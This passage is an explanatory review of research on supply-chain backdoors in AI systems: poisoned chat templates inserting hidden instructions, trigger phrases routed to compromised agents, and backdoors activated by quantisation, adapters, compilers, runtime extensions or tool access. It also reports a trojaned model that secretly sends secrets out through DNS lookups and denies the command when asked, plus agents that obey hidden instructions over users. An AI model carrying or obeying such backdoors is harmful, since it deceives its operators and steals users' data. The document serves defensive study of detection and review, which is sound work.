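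A company that monitored only accuracy and speed would probably have missed even the banner, although anyone who read one answer would have seen it. On six of seven benchmarks, the model's score changed by less than two percentage points, because the scoring program extracts the answer and ignores the text around it. On the seventh, image captioning, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.89 because the scorer compares whole captions. The gate added less than 0.5% to the average response time.

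### A drop that the defences cannot explain

Arif and colleagues also ran the gate behind four defences. One inspected the metadata and another scanned the wrapper. The third was PromptShield, a detector for text that tries to slip instructions into a model. The fourth was a set of Sigstore signatures that covered the weights and packages but left out the wrapper and metadata. The outcome they measured was payload success, the share of trials in which the gate opened and the altered output was still visible at the end. Their main results cover five models:

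| Model | No defence | Partial signing | Metadata inspector | Wrapper scanner | PromptShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

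Payload success fell by between 0.12 and 0.23 under partial signing, which should have had no effect. The attacker did not touch the weights, so their signature is valid, and the wrapper runs exactly as it would without one. A drop in payload success therefore does not show that a defence stopped some of the attacks.

Arif and colleagues attribute values below 1.00 to the way software renders, parses or filters the answer. Verifying a signature on the weights does none of these things. Perhaps the trials with defences used a different mix of tasks, or a stricter rule for counting a banner as visible. Either would lower the values even if the defence had no effect.

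The metadata inspector raises a similar problem. Arif and colleagues explain that it misses the full gate because the metadata contains only hashes and no readable condition. It should therefore have had no effect. A static scanner that applies the same rules to the same file also gives the same result each time, so it should block either every trial of a given bundle or none. A drop of about a fifth does not fit either outcome.

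The gaps between the columns are also regular. The wrapper scanner's figure is exactly 0.02 below the metadata inspector's for all fifteen models, and the metadata inspector's is exactly 0.02 below the figure for partial signing for fourteen of them. Four unrelated defences should vary more from model to model. This suggests that much of the reduction came from something the trials had in common, though the published results do not show what.

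A cautious reader could treat partial signing as a placebo and compare the other defences with it. By this comparison, PromptShield lowered payload success by 0.06 or 0.07, far less than the 0.18 to 0.30 measured against the undefended runs. Even the smaller estimate is valid only if the unexplained factor affected every column equally.

The payload success figures also don't show how often the wrapper scanner flagged the gate or how many benign wrappers it would have flagged, which is what a company would most want to know about a scanner. The safest conclusion is that none of the four defences reliably prevented the banner.

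### A phrase that has to reach the right agent

A few months earlier, the same three researchers had studied an attack in which the user supplies half of the condition. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) considers services in which a client agent divides a request into parts and sends each to a specialised remote agent. If another company runs a remote agent, the client sees that agent's answers but not its prompt template.

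Suppose a customer asks the help-desk assistant when a parcel will arrive and which address is on the account. The client agent sends the first question to a delivery agent and the second to an accounts agent. An attacker has altered the template of one of the accounts agents and adds a harmless-looking phrase to the second question. The attack should succeed only if the question with the phrase reaches the altered agent.

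The attacker cannot simply choose the agent. In the experiment, a simulated dispatcher made the choice at random, and the probability that a part of the request reached the compromised agent was

α × A + ρ × A × K, with a maximum of 1.

Here A is 1 if this part concerns an account, K is 1 if it contains the phrase, and each is 0 otherwise. α is the probability that an account request reaches the compromised agent without the phrase, and ρ is how much the phrase adds to that probability. If α were 0.3 and ρ were 0.4, the agent would receive 30% of account requests without the phrase and 70% of those with it. If the template then worked in 80% of cases, an attack using the phrase would succeed 56% of the time.

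Arif and colleagues optimised which part of the request should carry the phrase, where the altered text should sit in the agent's prompt, and how large ρ should be. Optimising ρ is difficult to reconcile with the rest of their threat model, which assumes that the attacker does not modify the routing mechanism. In the simulation ρ is an adjustable number, whereas a real attacker would have to find wording that leads a real dispatcher to select the agent. The researchers acknowledge that their routing model is abstract and does not represent any particular product.

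The experiments covered three small open models, Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, with 50 runs for each configuration. The agents were connected in a star, a chain or a branching network without loops. An attack counted as successful if the compromised agent's output contained a reserved marker that clean agents never produce. Before optimisation, the attack succeeded in 10% to 40% of runs when both parts were present. After full optimisation, the average across the three layouts was 60% to 65%, with 30% to 40% in the worst layout and 100% in the best. With only 50 runs, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate between about 28% and 54%.

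The researchers also ran controls with one part missing. They describe the activation rates in these controls as near zero, but some of their figures are much higher. After full optimisation, the rates with the altered template alone include 0.4 for Gemma, 0.5 for Mistral and 0.2 for LLaMA, and those with the user's phrase alone include 0.1 and 0.2. The phrase-only rates are puzzling, because without the altered template no agent had been told to produce the marker.

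A template that activates in half of all ordinary requests is not benign on its own, at least when someone runs it. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have a 97% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in five requests. At an activation rate of 0.2, the tester would need 14 requests for a 95% chance. In those configurations the attack behaves more like an unreliable backdoor in one agent than a strict conjunction, and ordinary testing of that agent would probably expose it if the tester recognised the behaviour as wrong.

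The researchers tested several automated filters, including PromptGuard, which looks for prompt attacks, and four versions of Llama Guard, which classifies unsafe messages. They placed the filters either before the dispatcher or after the agents' answers and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Before optimisation, the filters caught a fair number of attacks, and the larger Llama Guard versions did best. After optimisation, every score fell sharply, and the smaller filters detected almost nothing. The researchers also report that system-level controls, such as restrictions on which tools an agent may use, did not reliably stop the attack.

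Neither placement lets a filter read the phrase and the hidden template together, which is the researchers' main explanation for the failure. That is plausible, but the choice of payload could also explain it. The successful attack produced a harmless marker, and a classifier trained to recognise dangerous content is unlikely to flag a meaningless token. A test in which the compromised agent leaked an address would be a fairer test of the output filters.

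This attack is also only partly split across the deployment's components. The user's phrase is not a stored component, so no signature or bill of materials could cover it. The attacker changes only one stored file, the remote agent's template. If another company runs that agent, the help-desk company cannot review the template, but it can test the agent from outside or require its supplier to show which template is in use.

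### A chat template that nobody opens

Fogel and colleagues ran the best-controlled of the three experiments, and their attack is the simplest. They replaced the chat template inside a GGUF file and left the weights alone. If the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the new template inserts a hidden instruction at the start of the model's input, above the operator's instructions. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original template.

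The experiment covered eighteen open models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, which combined the original or the poisoned template with questions that did or did not contain the trigger. In the main test, the trigger was a polite request for precision, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

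With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. Adding only the trigger or only the poisoned template changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%. The drop therefore cannot be explained by the trigger itself confusing the models or by the poisoned template damaging them in general.

Larger models mostly obeyed the hidden instruction more reliably. Among the Llama models, accuracy under attack was 19.2% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-4B was the main exception and still answered 67.6% correctly. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit in this way, but they do not claim to have shown causation. They did not test the strongest proprietary models, which might treat such an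 instruction differently.

In another test, the hidden instruction told the model to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models included it in about 90% of triggered answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. None included it in the other three conditions.

A tester who never uses the trigger can't detect this attack from the model's behaviour, because the model receives the same input as it would from the original template. But an attacker who wants many victims has to choose a phrase that people use, so a large enough set of realistic messages would probably include it. The tester would then have to notice that the answer was wrong. For example, one model under attack said that Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to be a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. A casual reader would probably accept this, but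 a test with an answer key would catch it.

Running the model file in different software would not help detect a malicious template, because the template is stored in the file and every inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its answers, executes it. Fogel and colleagues repeated the test on three models with four engines, and the results differed by less than five percentage points on average. Unlike the second compiler in Wheeler's test, a second engine therefore provides no independent check. A useful comparison would keep the engine and weights the same and swap in the developer's original template.

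### From wrong answers to harmful actions

The same attack can do more damage when the model controls tools. Fogel and colleagues poisoned the template of a model that operated Browser Use, an open-source agent that controls a web browser, and asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was a pair of labels that appear on any card-payment form, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. The card was fake and everything ran on the researchers' own machine.

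In three other runs, the agent only researched products and sent nothing. Those runs had no trigger, but they also had a different task, so they are a weaker control than the four-condition design. The researchers did not repeat the checkout with a clean template, reasoning that a clean template contains nothing to activate.

Nothing seemed wrong to the user, but the browser's network log recorded a request to an unfamiliar server. A company that tested a complete purchase and examined its outgoing connections could therefore have detected the theft without reading the template or knowing the trigger, but only if the test reached the payment page.

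The OpenHands demonstration left similar evidence. In five runs, a request to prepare a web application for production led the coding agent to add a link to an attacker's script. In five runs without the trigger, the generated files contained nothing suspicious. The agent did not mention the script in its summary of the changes, and no part of OpenHands flagged it. But the added line was visible in the generated page, so a programmer who reviewed the code could have found it.

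The two demonstrations, with seven and ten runs, can show that an attack is possible but are too small to measure how often it succeeds. To measure the success rate, Fogel and colleagues carried out 3,868 runs across three models on two standard collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. On AgentDojo, the poisoned template made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's goal in 61% of triggered runs, GPT-OSS-20B in 69% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

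On Agent Security Bench, the attacker wanted the agent to use a malicious tool. Mistral-8B did so in 83% of triggered runs and GPT-OSS-20B in about 34%. However, GPT-OSS-20B also chose the malicious tool in 17% of runs with a clean template and no trigger, so not all of the 34% can be attributed to the template.

The experiments also included the defences that come with these benchmarks. Most of them mark documents and tool results as untrusted, so that the model won't follow instructions inside them. These had almost no effect, because the template puts its instruction in a part of the input that the model treats as authoritative. A defence that restricts which instructions the model follows did reduce Mistral-8B's attack success rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task. That makes the defence unacceptable in practice, but it partly worked, so the claim that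 the attack bypassed every defence is somewhat inaccurate.

In most failed attacks on AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space before it finished reasoning, so Fogel and colleagues did not interpret its lower rate as a sign of caution. In every successful attack, the model explicitly acknowledged the hidden instruction in its written reasoning and gave it priority. A monitor that read this reasoning might have caught the attacks as they happened, but the researchers did not test one. Such a monitor would not work on a model that writes out no reasoning.

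### Hugging Face's scans and its response

Fogel and colleagues support their claim that Hugging Face's scanners miss poisoned templates with a screenshot of one completed scan of a modified Phi-4 model. One scan is a small sample, but the result is easy to believe because the scanners had no rule that the file would have broken. Arif and colleagues uploaded their wrapper application to Hugging Face and GitHub, and it also triggered no automated security warning. Neither result shows that a scanner designed for templates or wrappers would fail.

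Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. The company replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate change, though it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust. This has some logic, since a hosting site cannot vouch for every file that strangers upload, but it leaves the check to users, most of whom do not know that the template is a program.

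The template alone contains the trigger, the condition and the hidden instruction, so the experiment shows a gap in which components are checked more than a limit on what single-component checks can detect. Checking the template would be worthwhile even if strict conjunctions turned out to be undetectable. The attacker could make the template harder to read. Fogel and colleagues warn that this would defeat simple pattern-matching, but they did not test disguised templates on human reviewers.

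### Harder tests that nobody ran

A stronger test of single-component review would use two changes that each have a legitimate purpose. The campaign banner in the help-desk example uses such a pair, since companies do support several display styles and change their settings. None of the three experiments does. The wrapper in the metadata experiment contains an odd branch, and the poisoned chat template contains an explicit instruction to misbehave. In the routing study, the researchers reasonably withheld the exact trigger and template text to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot judge whether the template looks harmless.

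Another useful experiment would be to give testers an assembled system without telling them the trigger, and count how many tests they need to find the behaviour. In all three studies, the people who measured the attack already knew the trigger. Their results show how reliably an attacker can activate the behaviour, but do not directly estimate how long it would stay hidden from a competent tester with a realistic budget.

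Fogel and colleagues believe that a scanner looking for a few structural patterns would have flagged the poisoned files in their evaluation, but they have not reported how many it would flag among the 3,130 distinct templates they counted on Hugging Face. Even a scanner that caught every poisoned template would be of little use if reviewers also had to dismiss hundreds of false alarms.

All three studies also worked with human-readable text. They changed neither the weights nor the tokenizer, which processes every request after the template has run. An attacker who hid part of the behaviour in the weights or tokenizer would leave less for reviewers to find in the text files.

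## Experiments with weights, converters, adapters and runtimes

A reviewer can read a chat template but can only test a weights file, and the results apply only to the form of the model that was tested. Most companies change that form before deployment by reducing the model's numerical precision, adding an adapter, compiling it for their hardware or connecting it to tools. Researchers have built models that behave well before one of these steps and badly after it.

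A signature on the original weights does not protect against this, because a converter writes a different file with a different hash. The company could also sign the new file, and a build record could accurately state that a non-malicious converter made it from the signed weights, but neither is evidence of how the new model behaves.

### Quantisation

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse grid. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1, and a simple model refuses a request only if three of its weights add up to more than 1. If each weight is 0.34, the sum is 1.02 and the model refuses. Quantisation rounds each weight to 0.3, so the sum falls to 0.9 and the model complies, although each weight changed by only 0.04.

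Hong and colleagues used quantisation to activate backdoors before today's language models existed. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats their experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, a standard collection of small images. At full precision, the classifier with the quantisation-activated backdoor was about 83% accurate on normal images, as was one with an ordinary backdoor. At 8-bit precision, both backdoors worked in more than 90% of trials.

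Egashira and colleagues brought the attack to language models in 2024. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, built on their method, which has three stages:

1. The attacker trains the model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, the attacker works out which values the quantiser would round to the same result. With steps of 0.1, for example, anything between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3.
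3. The attacker trains the model again on clean data, but keeps every weight within its range.

The repaired model behaves well at full precision. Quantising it brings back the malicious model from the first stage, because each weight is still within the range that rounds to the same quantised value.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF files. A volunteer who converted a model prepared for this attack would publish the malicious version without knowing it.

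Dardini and colleagues trained two English-to-Ukrainian translation models to swap words such as "enemy" and "ally", then tested them on invented military radio messages. At full precision, neither model swapped any of these words. At 8-bit precision, NLLB-200 swapped 56% of them and M2M100 swapped 83%. At 4-bit precision, the rates were 82% and 85%, respectively.

The quantised models need no trigger phrase, so this attack is much easier to detect than most backdoors. At a swap rate of 82%, a tester who checked two messages would have about a 97% chance of seeing a swap, if the errors were independent. But the tester would have to run the quantised model and check those specific words. When M2M100 was quantised to 4 bits, its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 33.4 to 31.3. A company that looked only at this score might accept the drop as a normal effect of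 shrinking the model.

The rates may be lower on real messages, because a language model wrote both the training and the test messages from similar templates. Dardini and colleagues acknowledge that such regular wording could make the swaps easier to learn.

The other experiment, on political summaries, is weaker evidence. Quantising Llama-3.2-1B moved its summaries to the right by up to 0.33 on an automatic classifier's scale from 0 to 1. However, the final training stage used left-leaning texts instead of neutral ones, so the full-precision model may have leaned left before quantisation. The experiment shows that the two versions differ, but not that the full-precision one would have passed a test of neutrality.

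An attacker who publishes a model also has to guess how users will quantise it. Dardini and colleagues prepared NLLB-200 for an attack under 8-bit quantisation. The model swapped 84% of the words in 8-bit, 46% in a 4-bit format called NF4, and 5% in two other 4-bit formats. For M2M100, the rate fell from 86% in 8-bit to about 6% in all three 4-bit formats. A company could therefore escape an attack by choosing a format the attacker didn't expect, but only by luck. These differences also mean that a clean test in one format is weak evidence that the model will behave well in another.

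The quantised file that will be deployed is the component to examine. The full-precision original is useful mainly for comparison. *ReQOR* (2026), for example, proposes to repair a quantised model using the original's computations as a reference. A user who has downloaded only a GGUF file from a volunteer doesn't have that reference.

### Adapters on a quantised model

In these attacks, the attacker supplies the whole model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that supplying only an adapter can be enough. The experiments used LoRA, the most common kind.

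The company tests a model with weights W + D, where W is the base model's weights and D is the adapter's changes to them. It then quantises the base model and deploys Q(W) + D, where Q is the quantisation method. The tested and deployed models differ only by the rounding error, Q(W) − W. If the base model is public, the attacker can calculate this error in advance for any common quantisation method.

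Li and colleagues trained adapters to react to the rounding error from quantisation. At full precision, an adapter had to answer every input correctly. After quantisation, it had to give the attacker's answer to one chosen class of inputs and still answer all others correctly. The attacker never modifies the base model or the converter, so both can have valid signatures.

The experiments started from three published adapters. One decides whether content is safe, and the attack made it approve requests in a restricted category such as controlled drugs. Another labels the sentiment of financial texts, and the attack changed its "negative" labels to "neutral". The third selects a function for a program to call, and the attack made it select a different one.

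At full precision, the moderation adapter gave the attacker's answer to 7% of the target inputs, the same rate as the benign version. The finance adapter did so for 1% and the function-calling adapter for none. After 4-bit quantisation, the rates rose to 48–94% for moderation, 94–100% for finance and 88–98% for function calling, depending on the method.

The attack also worked, though less reliably, with settings the attacker had not prepared for. In the worst case, the moderation adapter succeeded on 25% of target inputs. With 4-bit conversion tools outside the training set, the three adapters succeeded on 40% to 78%. With an 8-bit tool, the rates were 12% to 16%, probably because a finer grid produces smaller rounding errors for the adapter to react to.

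Inspecting the adapter file would probably not have revealed the attack. One measure of the total size of the adapter's changes to the model was 14.85 for the malicious moderation adapter and 14.82 for the benign one. Li and colleagues compared only three such summary statistics, so a detector trained on many malicious adapters might do better.

Testing the deployed combination reveals the attack, provided the test includes the target inputs. The malicious moderation adapter did better than the benign one on all other inputs. With the base in NF4 format, its F1 score was 94.4%, against 90.2% for the benign adapter. A company choosing between them on a benchmark without drug-related requests would have chosen the malicious one. When the researchers tested labelled examples for each correct answer before and after quantisation, they rejected the malicious adapters in 99% to 100% of test batches.

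### Merging, and the order of the steps

A company can keep an adapter in a separate file, or merge it by adding its changes to the base model's weights. It can quantise before or after merging. These choices can determine whether an attack works.

Li and colleagues compared their attack with an older method for attacking whole models, which they modified to produce an adapter. The table gives the share of target inputs that received the attacker's answer, averaged over five quantisation methods.

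| Attack and task | Only the base quantised | Base and adapter quantised separately | Merged, then quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack, moderation | 75% | 77% | 54% |
| New attack, finance | 99% | 98% | 43% |
| New attack, function calling | 94% | 94% | 63% |
| Older method, moderation | 16% | 94% | 23% |
| Older method, finance | 2% | 87% | 0.4% |
| Older method, function calling | 0% | 48% | 0% |

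The older finance adapter is almost harmless in two columns, but its attack succeeds 87% of the time in the other. All three cases use the same input files, so a bill of materials that listed only those files and their hashes would not distinguish them. It would also have to include the steps, their order and their settings.

Merging first weakened the new attack but did not reliably stop it. With the function-calling adapter, the attack's success rate was 1.6% under one quantisation method and 98.4% under another.

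People also merge several models to combine their skills. *BadMerging* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who contributes one model to such a merge. Merging usually scales down each contributor's changes, which can weaken an ordinary backdoor, so the paper introduces one that survives. This is not a strict conjunction, because the contributed model already contains the backdoor and a sufficiently good inspection could find it before the merge.

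Two adapters could in principle form a strict conjunction. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request when an internal score is above zero, and the score is normally 1.0. Each adapter has a useful purpose but also lowers the score by 0.6. The model still refuses with either adapter alone, because the score is 0.4, but it complies with both, because the score is −0.2. In a real model, the adapters' changes to the weights do add, but their effects on the score don't add this neatly, because the layers transform the numbers in complicated ways.

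A site that hosted thousands of adapters could not test every pair, but a company that wants to use two particular adapters can much more easily test that one pair. Even if each publisher has supplied a test report for its own adapter, the company needs to load the two together, at the strengths it will use, and ask the model the kinds of question it should refuse.

### Compilation

A deep-learning compiler turns a model into a program that runs quickly on a particular chip. It combines operations and rearranges arithmetic, so the program can look very different from the original model.

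*ImpNet* (Clifford et al., 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor during compilation. The training data, the weights and the model's published structure are all clean, much as the source code was in Thompson's attack. To find the backdoor, a reviewer would have to examine the compiler or the compiled program. Running the program on ordinary inputs would not help much, because the trigger is a pattern extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

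*Your Compiler Is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can build a model whose backdoor becomes active when an unmodified compiler processes it. Compilers rearrange arithmetic, which changes a model's results very slightly because computers round numbers during calculations. The researchers built models in which these small differences activate the backdoor, so the trigger has no effect on the original model but works after compilation. Because the compiler is working normally, checking its signature or source code would not reveal the attack.

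Here the reviewer has to search the compiled model for triggers, since a search of the original would find nothing. This is harder than detecting the quantisation attacks above, which affect every input on a certain subject, because a test of the compiled model would reveal the behaviour only if one of the inputs contained the trigger. Comparing the original and compiled models on ordinary inputs has the same weakness, because their outputs would normally match.

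There is no official copy of the compiled model to compare with. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *(A)iSpy* that the compiled model depends on the original model, the software versions, the optimisation settings and the hardware. No public registry lists the correct result for each combination. A company could compile the model on two separate machines and compare the files, which might expose a malicious compiler on one machine. It would not expose a model crafted to exploit an honest compiler, because both machines would produce the same backdoor.

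### Runtime extensions

A runtime is the software that carries out a model's calculations. Many runtimes accept extensions from other developers, since no single team can support every chip. Rahaman and colleagues built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, which is widely used and can both train and run models. During training, such an extension can read and change the weights in memory.

The main attack needs an accomplice outside the runtime to put one poisoned picture into the training data. The picture has a wrong label, a trigger and a mark too faint for people to see. The extension detects the mark, feeds the picture to the model repeatedly, and increases the picture's effect on the weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training pictures, the backdoor worked in 0.3% of trials without the extension and 97.2% with it. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the rates were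 0.1% and 92.9%.

Rahaman and colleagues summarise their success rate as more than 97% on all three data sets, but their own results for two of them are between 92% and 96%. They also calculate that repeating the poisoned picture 200 times and multiplying its effect by five is equivalent to poisoning 20% of the data. The correct figure is 2%, because one picture in 50,000 is 0.002% and the two steps together multiply that by a thousand. The mistake doesn't invalidate the measured success rates, but it leaves unclear which settings produced them.

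Splitting the attack made it hard to find in the data. When poisoned pictures made up 2.5% of the data in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two filters detected at least 90% of them, but the filters missed the split attack's single picture every time. Five malware scanners also failed to flag the extension, which Rahaman and colleagues attribute to a lack of rules for this kind of program. A signature would show only who published the extension.

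Once training ends, the backdoor is in the weights, so a company that runs them on another server has no malicious extension to find. A reviewer would need to examine the extension's code on the training machines, which may belong to another organisation. Testing the final model would reveal the backdoor only if the tester used the trigger. Three established methods for finding or removing backdoors also failed when the trigger was a slight warp of the picture.

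The same extension can record the company's training settings, which may have taken weeks of computing to find, and hide them in the weights for an accomplice to read. Ordinary tests of the model's answers would almost certainly miss this leak. In the experiment, the settings took up only 14 bits, and hiding them changed perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, by at most 0.0024. The researchers recovered the settings without error in all 57 runs.

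These two attacks alter the weights during training. Rahaman and colleagues also describe an extension that changes a clean model's output scores while the model is in use. The weights file would then always match its official hash, and a test could reveal the problem only if it included the extension.

### Random-number generators

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the weights untouched. It attacks diffusion models, image generators that gradually turn random noise into a picture that fits the user's prompt. With a fixed prompt and fixed settings, the starting noise determines the picture. The researchers replaced the function that supplies this noise with one that always returned numbers chosen by the attacker. A compromised software package or container image could make the same replacement on a company's server.

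In 100 trials on each of three Stable Diffusion models, repeated runs with the attacker's chosen prompt produced pictures with a similarity score of exactly 1, meaning they were identical. Ordinary runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.18 on average. This confirms that the attacker controls the noise, but a perfect score is to be expected, because these models are designed to produce the same picture from the same noise and prompt. Many artists fix the noise so that they can reproduce a picture.

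The attacker has much less control over pictures made from other prompts. When the researchers fixed the noise without knowing the prompt, the similarity to the attacker's picture was 0.22 at the usual settings, compared with 0.11 for truly random noise. Two ordinary pictures from the same prompt are about that similar. The results therefore don't support the claim that the attack makes the user's prompt irrelevant.

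You and colleagues also report that 98% to 100% of the attack's pictures passed a safety filter, although the attacker had aimed for pictures that the filter should block. They give cosine distances of 2.2 and 2.6 between these pictures and the user's prompt. A cosine distance cannot be greater than 2, so at least this measurement is not what they describe, and the filter results need an independent check.

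The paper calls the attack "inherently undetectable", which is fair for checks that look only at the weights. Filters that check one picture at a time might miss it too. But a tester could expose it by entering the same prompt twice on the deployed service without fixing the noise, because the two pictures would be identical. This test takes less than a minute and doesn't require knowing the attacker's prompt.

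The review needs to cover the installed library as it runs. Reading the library's official source code might not help if another package replaces the function when the program starts. Comparing the installed packages' hashes with an approved list would catch a tampered copy, and an expected-source policy could block a package from an unknown publisher.

### Weights that misbehave only when given tools

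In all the attacks so far, some step or component changed the model's calculations. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), researchers at the security company JFrog, kept the calculations the same and changed what the model was allowed to do. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, they trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B, an open language model, in about three hours on one Apple computer. In an ordinary chat, the adapted model just answers questions. If it has a shell, a tool that runs commands on a computer, it uses its first turn to read a secret from the machine and send it to the attacker, then answers the user normally.

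The secret leaves through the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. Many companies that block other connections still allow these lookups, because little software works without them. On a test network that blocked all other connections, the model still delivered the secret in five of six tool formats. All the secrets used were fake.

The main test combined five formats for calling tools with nine sets of conditions, such as a missing secret or no network. The model behaved as intended in all 45 cases, including the five in which it had no shell and did nothing. The original Qwen3-8B never attempted the theft in 24 comparison runs, so the adapter was responsible.

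This is close to a strict conjunction, because the weights pass a chat test, the software that gives the model its tools is harmless, and the theft happens only when the two run together. The adapter file contains no executable code for a malware scan to find.

The behaviour is nevertheless easy to reveal on the deployed system. Any first request triggers it, so one test conversation is enough if the shell is connected and someone reads the command log. A thousand chat tests without a shell would find nothing. The user sees nothing wrong, but the theft appears in the log as an ordinary line of text. The command was identical in all 42 runs that issued one.

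When asked what it had done, the model did not disclose the command in any of ten attempts. System prompts telling it to run no commands failed in all 20 trials. Taking away the shell worked better, because the model then did nothing. This contradicts Haryati and Zychlinski's conclusion that prompting, though unreliable, is the victim's only way to stop the behaviour. A network that answered lookups only for approved addresses also kept the secret from getting out, although the model still tried to send it.

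The researchers tested only one fairly small model, with six opening messages. They also admit that one version passed their checks at first even though it worked only with prompts like those they had tested. A company's testers could make the reverse mistake of approving a model after trying it with only one arrangement of tools and prompts.

Other conditions would be harder to reproduce than the presence of a shell. Haryati and Zychlinski describe SilentCall, an attack by Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) in which an agent starts stealing credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. Before then, a tester could run the exact production system, with all its tools, and not see the theft unless they also changed the date.

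## How well human and automated reviewers find malicious changes

The experiments so far did not test human reviewers. Other researchers have measured how often people and programs notice dangerous changes. Most of them tested reviewers on flaws that could be found in one place. Such flaws are easier to find than a split attack, but reviewers still missed many of them.

### Developers reviewing code with planted flaws

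In an online experiment reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 developers reviewed a code change without knowing the study was about security. For 80 of them, the change allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. For the other 66, the change contained a less familiar flaw with the same cause, a failure to check what the user enters. In the first group, 52 developers (65%) found the flaw, compared with 14 (21%) in the second.

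The researchers then told the developers who had missed the flaw that the change contained a vulnerability and let them look again. On this second look, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw did. In all, 60 developers (41%) never found the vulnerability in their change. The change also contained an ordinary bug, which some developers mistook for the vulnerability. An attacker could perhaps exploit this by planting an ordinary bug for the reviewer to catch.

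In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether better instructions help reviewers find security flaws. The 150 developers in the study reviewed a code change with two flaws, an error message that exposed sensitive data and an outdated method for protecting passwords. The researchers gave some developers no instructions about security and asked the others to focus on it, with or without a checklist.

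| Instructions | Developers | Found the exposed data | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with a checklist written for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues report that focusing on security raised the share of developers who found at least one flaw from 24% to 72%. They describe these developers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share itself tripled. Checklists made no significant difference, even when they covered exactly the flaws in the change.

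Based on these figures, at least one of two independent reviewers would notice the exposed data about 6% of the time without security instructions and 71% of the time with them. In practice, a second reviewer probably helps less than this, because colleagues tend to have similar training and overlook similar things. Requiring two approvals may therefore achieve little if neither reviewer is thinking about security.

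Both experiments used volunteers, and the flaws looked like honest mistakes. Nobody was trying to mislead the reviewers or hide part of a flaw in another component. No published experiment appears to have tested human reviewers on a split attack, but some developers made assumptions that would help one succeed. One who missed the weak password protection told Braz and colleagues, "I was expecting that this could be configured in another part of the software." Another assumed that somebody else would do a security assessment.

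### The "hypocrite commits"

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without telling them. They looked for places where the kernel already met some of the conditions for a vulnerability, then wrote small patches that seemed to fix a minor bug but supplied the missing condition. For example, a patch might release memory to stop a leak, even though code elsewhere would still use that memory. This is close to a split attack, except that other people had already written one half in good faith.

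Wu and Lu emailed a few patches to the kernel's maintainers under false names. They say they waited for a maintainer to respond, then pointed out the flaw and offered a correct patch, so that no vulnerability entered the kernel. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted their paper, but they later withdrew it (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026, *PRWeaver*).

Kernel developers objected that the researchers had experimented on volunteers without their consent and wasted their time. Critics also disputed the university ethics board's decision that the project was not research on human subjects. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, said he would reject further contributions from the university, and developers began re-examining its earlier patches. The researchers apologised.

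The study is weak evidence of how often reviewers miss such patches, because it involved only a handful of attempts and accounts of the results differ. The kernel's Technical Advisory Board concluded that maintainers had rejected or ignored every patch that was actually faulty, which is a more favourable account of the maintainers than the paper gives. The idea behind the patches is still important, because a reviewer who reads only the changed lines can't tell that they complete a vulnerability.

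### Language models as reviewers

Researchers can test automated reviewers on private copies of a repository, which avoids the ethical problem. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as reviewers of pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must approve before they enter the shared code. They reversed 150 published security fixes, restoring the old vulnerabilities, and presented each reversal with 15 misleading descriptions. They then kept the roughly 1,000 pull requests that at least one of two small models had approved. The reviewers' instructions did not mention security.

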